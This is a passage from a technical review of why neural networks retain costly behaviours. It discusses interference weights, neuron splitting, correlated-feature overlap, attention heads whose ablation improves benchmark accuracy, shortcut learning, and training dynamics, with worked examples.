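The entries of 1 connect each feature to its own reconstruction, and the entries of −1 connect it to the other's. All four are virtual weights, which are the net effects of routes through the shared neuron rather than weights in the network itself. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the unwanted ones interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* and define them in two ways. One definition compares each virtual weight with its value in an ideal network with room for every feature. The other depends on whether deleting the virtual weight would raise the loss. In this example, the −1s are interference weights under both definitions.

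Replacing the −1s with zeros would make every reconstruction perfect, but no choice of the two real weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, does this. The unwanted entries equal $w_1w_2$ and the useful ones equal $w_1^2$ and $w_2^2$, so the unwanted entries can be zero only if one of the useful ones is also zero.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, tested this on a larger model of the kind Olah and colleagues had designed. The model compresses 128 features into 16 dimensions and computes 128 outputs from them, which gives 16,384 virtual weights. Arora and colleagues trained a method to rank these weights by how much they help, then set all but the highest-ranked to zero. Removing some of the weights brought the loss below that of the full model, so the removed weights were harmful on balance.

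Gradient descent had not removed the harmful connections because it couldn't adjust them individually. Arora and colleagues kept the weights leading into the narrow layer fixed, so 16 trained weights determined all 128 connections to each output. Weakening one harmful connection would have changed many useful ones. This is the clearest demonstration that a network can perform worse than an edited version of itself and still have no obvious way to improve, although it comes from artificial data.

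In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found the same kind of connection in a network trained on real text. Their transformer has one layer and 2.9 million weights, which expand into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions in the text, internal features and outputs. For a sample of these, they measured how deleting each one changed the training loss.

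In one example, the model should predict "E" after the token "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The largest virtual weight on the direct route from "IN" to the output favours "utions" instead. "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection can only make predictions worse. It does very little damage because other routes through the network outweigh it. Its effect on the model's predictions is about a thousand times smaller than that of the strongest connections from "IN".

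This was typical. Harmful connections were common, but nearly all the most influential ones were helpful, and the most influential helpful connection had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one of the same type. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, about 48 per cent lowered the loss on average and roughly 40 per cent raised it, many by amounts too small to distinguish from zero. The total harm was about 8 per cent of the total benefit.

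Those tiny amounts may still matter in total. If the sample is representative and the effects are additive, the harmful connections would contribute almost 0.5 to a test loss of 3.38. The true figure could be quite different, because connections interact and some of the measured harm is noise. Even so, the calculation shows how interference could raise a network's loss considerably through many connections whose individual effects are too small to notice.

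The loss was still falling when Turner and colleagues stopped training, so more training might also have removed some of the harmful connections that remained.

### Adding neurons

If interference comes from crowding, more neurons should reduce it. This is hard to test because a wider network normally has more weights too, and could improve for that reason alone. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* by increasing the number of neurons while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed.

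In their simplest experiment, the input is a list of 32 yes-or-no values in eight groups of four, called clauses. The right answer is "yes" if all four values in at least one clause are "yes". They trained a network with eight neurons, then split each neuron into two and divided its inputs between the halves. They removed the smallest weights so that the split network had no more weights than the original, and continued training both networks. The unsplit network reached 78.7 per cent accuracy. Splitting the inputs at random raised this to 88.7 per cent, and splitting them so that each clause stayed together raised it to 99.4 per cent.

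The random split is the more informative result because it recovered about half of the improvement without giving the network a hint about the task. Keeping clauses together does give a hint, since the pattern of connections then encodes which inputs belong together. Kong and colleagues attribute the random split's improvement to fewer collisions between clauses. Two clauses can interfere within a neuron only if all eight of their inputs reach it, and the researchers estimate that halving each neuron's inputs makes this about 128 times rarer. But a split network also has more nonlinear units and more biases, which could help in other ways.

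The benefit was largest when many clauses shared few neurons, as the crowding explanation predicts, but it levelled off beyond about 16 clauses in the eight-neuron network. Adding neurons at a fixed budget also improved several image classifiers. Kong and colleagues did not test transformers.

Crowding cannot fully explain the sharing in the eight-neuron example, however, because eight neurons are enough for eight clauses. A neuron with a weight of 1 on each of its clause's four inputs and a bias of −3 gives a positive output only when all four are "yes". Eight such neurons solve the task without sharing, using a small fraction of the network's weights. Training had produced clear patterns of this kind for only four of the eight clauses. The gain from splitting suggests that extra neurons helped training find a solution that the original network could already have represented.

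In language models, features probably outnumber dimensions by so much that some overlap is unavoidable. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a known result about how far apart directions can be. If a layer of width $m$ holds $\nu$ directions of length 1, with $\nu$ greater than $m$, then

$$\max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j| \geq \sqrt{\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu - 1)}}$$

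When $\nu$ is much larger than $m$, the right-hand side is close to $1/\sqrt{m}$. For 50,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, at least one pair must have an overlap of 0.031 or more. With 4,000 dimensions, this bound falls to about 0.015. Squared error depends on the square of the overlap, so making a layer four times as wide cuts the unavoidable interference to roughly a quarter.

Liu and colleagues found that the loss of their toy models fell in proportion to $1/m$ across a wide range of feature frequencies, as long as the models represented all the features. Four families of open language models fitted the pattern. If they are right, a good part of the advantage of larger models comes from less interference, which extra width reduces steadily but never quite removes. The remaining error is larger for rare features, because common features tend to get directions with smaller overlaps. Rare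 examples are at a similar disadvantage in gradient descent, where they receive less correction.

### Overlap between related features

Most of this work assumes that features occur independently, but real features often occur together, which can make overlap between them useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks like those of Elhage and colleagues to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. The networks gave related words overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" strengthened the reading of "Christmas".

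The simplest case again has two features and one neuron. Suppose the features always appear together, each with a value of 1. Setting both weights to about 0.71 gives every virtual weight a value of 0.5. Each reconstruction then gets half of its value from its own feature and half from the other, and both are exact. Deleting the connections between the features, which look like interference weights, would halve both reconstructions. The arrangement $W = [1, -1]$, which suits rare and independent features, would fail here because the features would always cancel.

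Now suppose that one of the features appears alone in 10 per cent of the cases where either is present. In those cases the network outputs 0.5 for both, which is too low for the feature that is present and too high for the one that is absent. The squared error is 0.5 in these cases and 0 in the others, for an average of 0.05. With $W = [1, -1]$, the average would be 1.8. The overlap is clearly worth having, but whenever one feature appears alone, the network wrongly half-detects the other.

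Prieto and colleagues found that networks relied most on helpful overlap when the middle layer was very narrow or when training penalised large weights. To filter out interference, a network needs a direction of roughly full length for each feature. It can use much shorter directions when it exploits correlations, because related features help reconstruct one another. A network can also combine the two strategies, so that the overlaps provide most of the reconstruction while the ReLU and a negative bias suppress some of the false detections.

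This makes it harder to find costly behaviours by looking for overlap. Whether a connection between two features is harmful depends on how often the features occur together in the training data, so the weights alone are not enough to determine it. Turner and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it measures each connection's effect on the loss.

### What would make interference a behaviour

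Interference fits the general explanation well. In both the one-neuron network and Arora and colleagues' model, deleting only the harmful part lowers the loss, but removing the weights entirely would raise it. These are among the clearest cases available, and they show that the mechanism is possible and probably common.

Most interference, though, consists of many small errors that point in different directions and change from one input to the next, which nobody would call a behaviour. Olah and colleagues describe interference weights as essentially noise. When they trained two copies of a toy model from different random starts, the useful connections were strongly positive in both, but the interference weights were unrelated between the two. A behaviour that recurs across models is therefore unlikely to come from this kind of accidental overlap.

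Interference can explain a recognisable behaviour only if its errors take the same form across an identifiable set of inputs and are large enough to change what the network does. The connection from "IN" to "utions" meets the first condition but not the second, because the rest of the network outweighs its effect. The eight-neuron network comes closer to meeting both, if its mistakes fall mainly on the clauses it represented poorly. The GPT-2 head that suppresses repeated words meets both conditions, but it is an entire component with a describable function rather than a by-product of features sharing neurons.

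Overlap between related features is a more promising source. It produces the same error each time, a false hint of whatever usually accompanies the feature. The direction of the error depends on the training data, so different models should share it. For instance, a language model might be more likely to mention Christmas after reading about an election in December. Prieto and colleagues studied reconstruction rather than text generation, and they did not test whether overlaps cause such errors in a language model.

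The interference from many small overlaps can also add up. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. An attacker could choose changes whose interference all pushes in one direction. These failures can be large and consistent, but ordinary training data rarely contains such inputs, so the failures add almost nothing to the training loss and gradient descent does little to correct them.

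Even a large and consistent error would need a causal test. If the overlap between the two features causes the behaviour, reducing it with everything else unchanged should weaken the behaviour. If the capability also depends on the shared weights, networks of the same size that lack the behaviour should be worse at something else. This second comparison matters because a network may share neurons when it doesn't need to. In Kong and colleagues' task, sharing neurons measurably hurt the unsplit network's performance and splitting them clearly improved it, but eight neurons could have solved the task without sharing.

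## Attention heads whose removal improves a task

Nguyen and colleagues looked for small groups of attention heads whose removal makes a model better at a task without further training, whereas researchers usually ablate heads to find the ones a task needs. They found such a group for every model and task they tried. In their simplified attention model, training leaves behind a head of this kind, which gives an exact example of a costly behaviour on shared weights. It is much less clear whether the same process explains the gains in real models.

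### Searching for harmful heads

The experiments used versions of SmolLM3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 with about three billion weights each. The first two have 576 heads each, and Llama has 672. The four tasks were arithmetic, yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), choosing a sensible continuation of a short text (HellaSwag), and short Python exercises (MBPP).

Nguyen and colleagues search in two stages. They first switch off each head on its own, measure the model's accuracy on a "discovery" set of questions (2,000 for most tasks), and keep the ten heads whose removal raised accuracy most. They then try every pair and trio drawn from those ten. Including the ten single heads, this gives 175 candidates, and they pick the one with the largest gain. Finally, they measure the effect of removing the chosen heads on test questions that were not used in the search.

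The separate test set matters because the best of more than 700 ablations will look good partly by luck. In an earlier study, *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) switched off single heads in four layers of several models and reported a 16 per cent improvement on counting and probability problems, but they chose the best head using the same problems on which they scored it. Suppose a category has 70 problems, there are 50 heads to choose from, and removing any one head changes 14 results at random, with gains and losses equally likely. The best head would appear to improve accuracy by about 12 percentage points, even though none of the heads has a real effect.

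With separate test questions, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter's chosen groups still produced gains in all 12 cases, given here in percentage points:

| Task | Test questions | SmolLM3 | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Arithmetic | 1,000 | +13.10 | +1.40 | +6.30 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | +2.35 | +2.14 | +2.54 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | +1.29 | +1.63 | +2.14 |
| MBPP | 500 | +1.60 | +1.80 | +5.20 |

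The largest gain was SmolLM3's on arithmetic, from 70.40 to 83.50 per cent, which cut its errors by 44 per cent. Most of the other gains are small, and none has a confidence interval. The gain of 1.60 points on MBPP is only eight extra exercises. If the ablation fixed 24 answers and broke 16, the difference could easily be chance. The smallest gain in the table, 1.29 points on HellaSwag, is less likely to be chance because it is about 130 questions. Even if the ablation had changed 1,000 results at random, the typical net change would be only about 32. All twelve results were gains, which would also be very unlikely if the removals did nothing. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, though, that they don't know how much the chosen heads and the gains would vary with a different discovery set.

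### Two tasks that disagree about one input

To explain how training could produce such heads, they analysed a one-layer model with three heads that takes a list of three numbers as input. Let $U$, $V$ and $W$ each be $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be fixed positive numbers. On task A, the model receives $(U, V, 0)$ and should answer $bV$. On task B, it receives $(U, 0, W)$ and should answer $aU + cW$. $U$ is therefore a distraction on task A but useful on task B.

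The model's answer is a weighted sum of its three inputs. If the weights in this sum are $w_0$, $w_1$ and $w_2$, the average squared errors on the two tasks are

$$R_A = w_0^2 + (w_1 - b)^2, \qquad R_B = (w_0 - a)^2 + (w_2 - c)^2$$

Setting $w_1 = b$ and $w_2 = c$ causes no conflict, because each affects only one task. But the best value of $w_0$ is 0 for task A and $a$ for task B. Training counts the tasks equally, so the best joint value is $a/2$.

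Take $a = 2$, which makes the joint optimum $w_0 = 1$. On task A, the model adds an unwanted $U$ to every answer, for an error of 1. On task B, it includes only half of the $2U$ it needs, which also gives an error of 1. Now suppose that one head supplies all of $w_0$ and nothing else. Removing it sets $w_0$ to 0:

| | Error on task A | Error on task B | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model as trained | 1 | 1 | 1 |
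| Head removed | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Only the unwanted $U$ on task A removed | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Task A improves, task B worsens by three times as much, and the average error doubles. This agrees with the general result in Theorem 4.3, in which task A's error falls by $(a/2)^2$ and task B's rises by $3(a/2)^2$.

The last row of the table shows the result of editing the outputs without changing the weights, as in the test for a costly behaviour. The average error is 0.5 with the behaviour absent, 1 for the model as trained and 2 with the head removed, so both inequalities that define the puzzle hold. More training would not help, since the two tasks' gradients already balance at the joint optimum.

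### How one head comes to carry the disputed input

The joint optimum fixes only the total weight on each input, and the three heads can supply that total in many ways. Suppose that $b = c = 3$ and every head supplies a third of each weight. Removing any one head would leave $w_0$ at 2/3 and $w_1$ at 2, which would raise the error on task A from 1 to about 1.44. The explanation therefore needs a reason for the weight on $U$ to collect in one head.

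Theorem 4.2 supplies one. A head's contribution to the weight on a given input depends on four trained numbers, and while they are small it is approximately their product. Each of the four grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other three, so growth is very slow at first and then accelerates sharply. In the simplest case all four have the same value $u$, which grows at a rate of $u^3$ in suitable units and takes off at time

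$$\frac{1}{2u_0^2}$$

where $u_0$ is the starting value. A head that starts at 0.02 takes off at time 1,250, and one that starts at 0.01 would do so at time 5,000. Long before then, the first head has supplied all the weight that the input needs. The error that was driving the growth has disappeared, and the slower head stays close to where it started.

Each input goes to one of the three heads, independently and with equal probability. The head that gets $U$ therefore gets neither $V$ nor $W$ with probability $(2/3)^2 = 4/9$, the figure in Theorem 4.3. This is a lower bound on how often removing a head helps task A, because task A doesn't use $W$. Removing a head that carried both $U$ and $W$ would help task A just as much, while hurting task B even more. By the same formulas, task A can gain from losing a single head whenever different heads carry $U$ and $V$, which has a probability of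 2/3.

The proofs rely on strong assumptions. The model receives the three inputs already separated, and its heads cannot mix them. The initial weights are random and extremely small, the learning rate is small and fixed, and every step uses the exact gradient of a noiseless loss. Language models satisfy none of these conditions exactly. The argument needs at least the random start, because no head would take the lead if the heads started out identical.

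### A better answer outside the model

The conflict between the tasks is avoidable in principle. Every input reveals which task it belongs to, since the third number is 0 on task A and never 0 on task B. A model could use this to switch $U$ on and off:

$$f = bx_1 + cx_2 + ax_0x_2^2$$

Here $x_0$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the three inputs. On task A, $x_2$ is 0 and the answer is $bV$. On task B, $x_2^2$ is 1 and the answer is $aU + cW$. Both errors are zero.

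The simplified model can't represent this formula because it never multiplies one input by another. Nguyen and colleagues write that the weight on $U$ "cannot depend on which task generated the input". Their optimum is the best setting within a restricted class of models, and the harm is permanent only within that class. Adding a few ReLU neurons would remove the restriction.

This matters for applying the theory to language models, which have plenty of neurons and can easily distinguish a sum from a Python exercise. If a head in SmolLM3 helps with some other task and interferes with arithmetic, the model probably has the means to limit the head to the other task. We would then have to explain why training didn't produce that limit. The model may learn it too slowly, for instance, or the examples that call for it may be too rare, and the theorem doesn't cover these possibilities.

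### What the gains in real models could mean

Nguyen and colleagues say that their theory does not identify the cause of the gains in language models, and their experiments don't measure the quantities needed to test it. They report accuracy on benchmarks rather than loss on the training data, and removing heads could raise accuracy on arithmetic whether that loss rises, falls or stays the same. They also don't report how removing the heads affects other tasks, so there is no evidence yet that any other capability depends on those heads.

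A general test could miss that dependence. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing the five heads most important to a task, such as mathematics or rhyming, damaged performance on that task but left general language ability largely intact. A head that interferes with arithmetic could therefore be essential for another equally narrow task. The same study found a few "universal" heads in some models that affect several tasks.

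The gains could also be a side effect of setting outputs to zero, which removes a head's average output as well as the information it carries. On yes-or-no questions, for example, removing the average might only correct a tendency to say "yes" too often. Replacing each head's output with its average instead of zero would test this.

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict from the attention patterns of a code-writing model whether its next token would be right. They then zeroed the heads that mattered most to the classifier. In the best case, the largest model gained a net 271 correct answers out of 2,000, or 13.6 percentage points, at predicting where a line of Java should end. Half of the 2,000 were cases the model had originally got wrong, so the gain would be smaller on ordinary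 code if the model is usually right.

Removing a small number of heads helped whether their patterns had pointed towards correct answers or mistakes. Removing too many, often a few hundred, made every correct prediction wrong. Katzy and colleagues conjecture that a model contains several circuits, or groups of components, that can each produce the right answer, and that removing a few heads resolves the competition between them. On this account the removed heads may have no other use, so it is an alternative to the theory of conflicting tasks. Katzy and colleagues say the idea needs more research.

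### Languages, memory and repeated words

Researchers had reported helpful removals before, mostly in settings where they already suspected a particular conflict. In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) fine-tuned a multilingual model in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it in 15 languages. For each language, they estimated every head's Shapley value, here the average change in accuracy from switching the head on across many combinations of the other heads. Removing the heads with clearly negative values improved accuracy in all 15 languages, and significantly in 12 of them. Accuracy in Chinese, for example, rose from 73.5 to 77.2 per cent.

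One head had a positive value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for the other 14 languages. This is close to the two-task example, with Swahili as task B. But the fine-tuning loss counted only English, so it did not penalise mistakes in non-English languages, and this is enough to explain why the head's harm to them persisted. English accuracy also rose by a point after pruning. A conflict with Swahili during fine-tuning can't explain that, because the fine-tuning data contained no Swahili. The conflict might date from pretraining, which covered all the languages.

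On a second task, labelling parts of speech, removing 18 chosen heads raised accuracy in Chinese from 50.2 to 62.6 per cent. Removing 18 heads at random raised it to 55.3 per cent, so about two-fifths of the gain did not depend on which heads were removed.

In other cases, no model could avoid the conflict. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, gave language models a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and then asked for the capital. Some heads retrieved the answer from the model's memory and others copied it from the prompt. Across eight models, removing copying heads raised the share of answers based on memory from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent, and removing memory heads raised the share based on the prompt from 50.3 to 88.8 per cent.

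Which heads are harmful here depends on whether the user wants the model to trust the prompt. The text doesn't settle that, because a statement that contradicts the model's memory could be a mistake or an update. Unlike the simplified model's inputs, these prompts don't show which task they belong to, so a more flexible model would have the same problem. Since the harmful cases can't be identified from the input, neither answering from the prompt nor answering from memory counts as a costly behaviour here.

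The best evidence from a real language model concerns the GPT-2 Small head that suppresses repeated words. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found this head and a second of the same type while studying the sentences about Mary and John for *Interpretability in the Wild*. Removing the direct effect of either head widens the right name's lead over the wrong one, but the model already prefers the right name 99.3 per cent of the time, so there are few errors to correct. The heads harm the task mainly by lowering the model's confidence in the right name, which it gives an average probability of only 49 per cent.

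Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads lower the model's confidence to limit the loss when the model is wrong. When McDougall and colleagues removed the first head, the loss on ordinary web text rose by less than 0.02 on a total of about 3.03. The head's benefit is small, but it is in the loss itself rather than in a benchmark score, and Nguyen and colleagues would need to show a similar benefit for the heads they removed.

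It is still not clear why the head stays active on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Such sentences may be too rare to affect training. McDougall and colleagues don't know why suppression heads form. They suggest that the heads may serve to hedge, or to correct earlier layers that copy words too readily.

### A shortcut that heads could not isolate

Removing whole heads can also make two behaviours look harder to separate than they are. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that a single head, like a polysemantic neuron, can perform several unrelated functions, and that ablating the head disrupts all of them at once.

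Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied Laya, a model with 421 million weights that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each option has a short name, such as "billing", and a description of what it covers. To see whether the model relied on the name or the description, they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions. A version of Laya that they had fine-tuned picked the option with the right name and the wrong description in 58.8 per cent of 951 questions.

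They ranked all 448 heads by how much each contributed to this shortcut, using two sets of options, and tested the ranking on two others. No single head was responsible. Removing the top 80 cut the shortcut from 75.0 to 29.4 per cent on the test sets, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90.3 to 41.9 per cent. Removing 80 random heads left accuracy at 85.2 per cent, so the damage came from losing these particular heads. This result alone might suggest that the shortcut and the model's general ability were inseparable.

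Laya takes its score for each option from a special marker token. In a narrower intervention, Khan and colleagues blocked attention from each marker to its own option's name in four of the 28 layers, leaving the heads' other functions intact. Use of the shortcut fell from 75.0 to 19.4 per cent on the test sets, while accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed, at 90.0 per cent. The markers could still attend to the descriptions, which give the same answer as the names when nobody has swapped them.

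The shortcut did no harm during the original fine-tuning, because every name in the training data matched its description. Khan and colleagues then fine-tuned another copy of Laya on the same data plus extra examples, some with neutral names and some with names that didn't match their descriptions. This copy followed the misplaced name in only 10.9 per cent of questions, and its accuracy on ordinary questions was 87.5 per cent, against 86.4 per cent for the first version. A network of the same size could therefore do without most of the shortcut and lose no accuracy.

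## Whether further training removes the cost

Laya lost most of its shortcut once Khan and colleagues added training examples that penalised it. This suggests a general argument that hitchhiking should only ever be temporary. A costly behaviour raises the training loss, which produces a gradient against it. A large network has spare weights that could separate the behaviour from any beneficial capability, and training runs long enough to use them.

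Unlike dog breeding, gradient descent doesn't have to wait for a lucky mutation. This supports the argument that further training removes the cost only if there is a gradient to follow and it leads to a better setting. The speed of gradient descent doesn't show that a particular network has either.

### Missing gradients and unused weights

Further training may not remove a costly behaviour. A capability sharing its weights may produce an opposing gradient that cancels the gradient against the behaviour, or the examples where the behaviour is costly may be too rare to produce much gradient. The gradient can also fade when another part of the network learns to produce the right answers. The costly outputs then disappear, but the weights that produced them may remain.

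Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, observed this in small networks. Each input was a list of +1s and −1s. The right answer depended on some entries through a complicated rule. Other entries gave a spurious clue, which followed a simpler rule and usually agreed with the right answer. In one experiment, the right answer was the product of ten entries and the clue was the product of four others. The two agreed in 90 per cent of the examples, so a network that relied on the clue alone would be wrong in the other 10 per cent.

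The clue slowed learning of the real rule, but the networks had spare neurons. One group came to respond mainly to the clue and another to the entries that determined the answer. Even when the clue agreed with the answer 99 per cent of the time, the networks eventually learned the real rule perfectly. So far, this is what the removal argument predicts.

However, the neurons that responded to the clue kept responding to it, and the weights that carried their signal to the output stayed stable, especially when the clue was very reliable. This is probably because little gradient remains to remove anything once the network is confidently right on nearly every example. Qiu and colleagues reduced the reliance on the clue by retraining only the last layer on data in which the clue didn't help, which worked mostly by shrinking the weights on the clue's neurons. The network used largely separate neurons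 for the clue and the real rule, so shared weights can't explain why the reliance on the clue persisted.

Training may also leave spare weights unused. Kong and colleagues' network had enough neurons to give each clause its own, but only half of the clauses had one until the researchers split the neurons. A network's capacity for a better setting is therefore weak evidence that training will find it.

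### Balance and oscillation

Training can also change the balance. Rosenfeld and Risteski found this by recording the loss on every image while training a classifier, then selecting the images whose loss changed most in a single step. These fell into pairs of groups with opposing gradients, such as the planes and the other images with blue sky described earlier. In another pair, the images shared wheels and headlights, but some were labelled as cars and others as trucks.

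A small calculation shows how the groups balance. Suppose that 80 per cent of images with a blue sky show planes. Let the network's output on such an image be $z$, with a target of +1 for a plane and −1 for anything else. If the network can use only the sky, its average loss on these images is

$$0.8(z-1)^2 + 0.2(z+1)^2 = (z-0.6)^2 + 0.64$$

Training settles at $z = 0.6$, where the slopes from the two groups, −0.64 and +0.64, cancel. The loss is 0.16 on each plane and 2.56 on each of the other images. Ignoring the sky would give every image a loss of 1, so using it lowers the average loss but raises the smaller group's loss considerably. If the pictures also show wings or feathers, the network could identify the harmful cases from the input, and treating those birds as planes is a costly behaviour.

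Now write the output as $z = sw$, where $s$ is how strongly the network represents the sky and $w$ is how strongly later layers turn that into a vote for "plane". If $w$ is a distance $e$ from its resting value, a gradient step on $w$ with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies that distance by

$$1 - 2\eta s^2$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and $s = 2$, the factor is 0.2 and the error shrinks quickly. But $s$ tends to grow, because training strengthens the connections between layers to amplify useful signals, and this also amplifies the sky. At $s = 3.3$ the factor is about −1.18, so each step overshoots the resting point and lands slightly further away on the other side.

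Suppose the output is swinging between 1.1 and 0.1. The loss is 4.41 on each image without a plane when the output is 1.1, and 0.81 on each image with a plane when it is 0.1. The average loss is 0.89 at both ends, compared with 0.64 at rest, and the network can reduce the extra loss by representing the sky less strongly. The slope of the loss with respect to $s$ is $2w(z - 0.6)$. At rest this is zero, so nothing opposes the growth of $s$. When $w$ swings a distance $e$ to either side, the slope averages $2se^2$ over the two positions. This is always positive, so it pushes $s$ down.

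This is also why very small steps let the feature keep growing. The swings begin only when $s^2$ exceeds $1/\eta$, which happens at an $s$ of about 3.2 with a learning rate of 0.1 and about 14 with a rate of 0.005. At the smaller rate, the network stays close to the balance, where the two groups' gradients cancel, until $s$ reaches that value.

Real networks behaved similarly. Rosenfeld and Risteski fed a plain sky-coloured image to their classifier throughout training. Its internal response to the image grew rapidly, and its predictions swung between "plane" and other classes. The response then slowly declined, though less so in their second type of classifier, whose response kept growing when the steps were very small.

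A weaker response to the sky is not enough to stop the errors, because in the calculation $w$ could rise as $s$ fell and keep the output near 0.6. The errors disappear only if the network learns another signal that distinguishes planes from birds. Rosenfeld and Risteski report that their classifier came to rely on other signals, but oscillation can't supply a better signal where none is available.

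The feature also has to help some examples for the balance to arise. *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening* (2025) studies a network with three weights and two inputs, in which a large input $x_1$ is irrelevant and a small input $x_2$ is the right answer:

$$f(x) = \alpha\beta_1 x_1 + \alpha\beta_2 x_2$$

Both inputs share the weight $\alpha$, so increasing it to make better use of $x_2$ also amplifies any remaining reliance on $x_1$. If the loss is half the squared error, $x_1$ has a variance of 100 and $\alpha$ is 1.5, steps on $\beta_1$ become unstable at learning rates above about 0.009. At lower rates, gradient descent shrinks $\beta_1$ towards zero despite the shared weight, because no group of examples benefits from $x_1$.

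### Which examples benefit from large steps

Large steps don't help every group of examples. The threshold in the sky example is a case of the general rule that gradient descent becomes unstable in any direction where the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, exceeds $2/\eta$. The largest curvature often rises to about this value and then stays near it, a regime known as the edge of stability.

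Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, tested how this regime affects different examples. They trained a small network to tell cars from trucks until it reached the edge, then continued training two copies of it. One kept the same learning rate, while the other used half that rate and so left the edge for a time. They tracked 50 images of each of four types: typical images, ambiguous images, images altered to lie far from the average of their class, and typical images with the wrong label.

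Larger steps made the copy that stayed at the edge learn the altered and mislabelled images faster than the copy with smaller steps, but learn the typical and ambiguous ones more slowly.

For a group to gain, the gradients of its examples had to point together along the direction of steepest curvature. When Kwag and colleagues altered the unusual images by the same distance but in random directions, the advantage almost disappeared. The gradients also had to stay large. The main experiment used squared error, which keeps a sizeable gradient even on images the network already classifies confidently. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, the gradient on such images shrinks towards zero, and only the mislabelled images kept the advantage.

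For large steps to help remove a costly behaviour, the behaviour would have to meet the same conditions. Confident mistakes keep a large gradient under cross-entropy, so a consistent error on one recognisable kind of input is a reasonable candidate, unlike a scattered set of errors. However, large steps also made the network memorise the wrong answers for mislabelled images faster. The effect weakened as the number of classes grew, and all the main experiments used small networks and the exact gradient of the full training set.

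*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also supports a link between large steps and less reliance on misleading clues. It is less clear how far this applies to language models. Rosenfeld and Risteski found opposing groups when they trained GPT-2. For example, some writers put the full stop before a closing quotation mark and others put it after, and the losses on the two groups oscillated. But they also found that Adam, the usual kind of method for training language models, takes smaller steps where the curvature is high and follows a smoother path. Mircea and colleagues also found evidence against overshooting in language models. Language models may therefore get less of this correction than image classifiers trained by plain gradient descent.

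### When the rest of the network adapts

Long training can make a costly component harder to remove. The parts around it keep changing, and once they have adjusted to it, a component that was harmful when it appeared may become necessary.

Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006), in *From Bad to Good*, found that this was common in simulated evolution. They simulated populations of 1,000 RNA molecules, each 76 bases long, that copied themselves with occasional errors and no recombination. A molecule's fitness depended mainly on how closely its folded shape matched a target. They looked for mutations that lowered fitness when they arose but later became fixed. They counted a mutation as fixed if it spread to at least 95 per cent of the population.

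To see whether such a mutation was still harmful, Cowperthwaite and colleagues reversed it in the molecule's descendants, kept every later mutation, and recalculated the fitness. If fitness fell, the mutation had become useful. About 80 per cent of the initially harmful mutations that became fixed had become useful before they were fixed, although the paper's abstract says only "more than half". The rest had stayed harmful or neutral. The researchers attributed these to hitchhiking if the molecule had become at least as fit as its ancestor, and to chance if it was less fit.

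The 80 per cent figure covers only the harmful mutations that became fixed, roughly one in several thousand. In a random sample of those that did not, most stayed harmful. Mutations also had to be frequent enough for a second one to arrive before selection removed the first, and the two had to interact strongly enough to turn the harm into a benefit.

A neural network doesn't have to wait for a second mutation, since gradient descent adjusts all its weights at once. Suppose a weight $u$ produces an unwanted output and does nothing else, and another weight $v$ can cancel it:

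$$L_B = (u-v)^2$$

At $u = 1$ and $v = 0$, the loss is 1, and deleting $u$ would bring it to zero. Gradient descent lowers $u$ and raises $v$ at the same rate until both are 0.5. The loss is then zero, but deleting $u$ alone would raise it to 0.25. Training has removed the cost but kept $u$, which caused it, and $v$ now depends on $u$.

Deleting $u$ stops helping before training finishes. At $u = 0.6$ and $v = 0.4$, the unwanted output still adds 0.04 to the loss, but deleting $u$ would raise the loss to 0.16. Both inequalities from the start of the discussion hold here, even though $u$ supports no capability. Someone who ablated $u$ at this stage could easily infer a trade-off that doesn't exist.

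The remaining cost can last much longer if the cancellation sometimes fails. Suppose that $v$ has no effect on a few rare inputs, which adds $0.01u^2$ to the loss. Training now has to shrink $u$ and $v$ together. With a learning rate of 0.01, the difference between them halves about every 17 steps, but their common size halves only about every 6,900 steps. Training still removes the cost eventually, unless the network comes to use $u$ for something that is worth more than the cost and that it can't do in another way. It would then be a case of shared weights.

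Cowperthwaite and colleagues cite biological estimates that suggest why compensation may be more common than removal. In one virus, about 70 per cent of recoveries from a harmful mutation came from changes elsewhere in the genome rather than from reversing the mutation. By another estimate, each harmful mutation has about 12 possible compensating mutations. A large network probably also has many more weights that could offset a component than weights that produce it, though nobody seems to have counted them.

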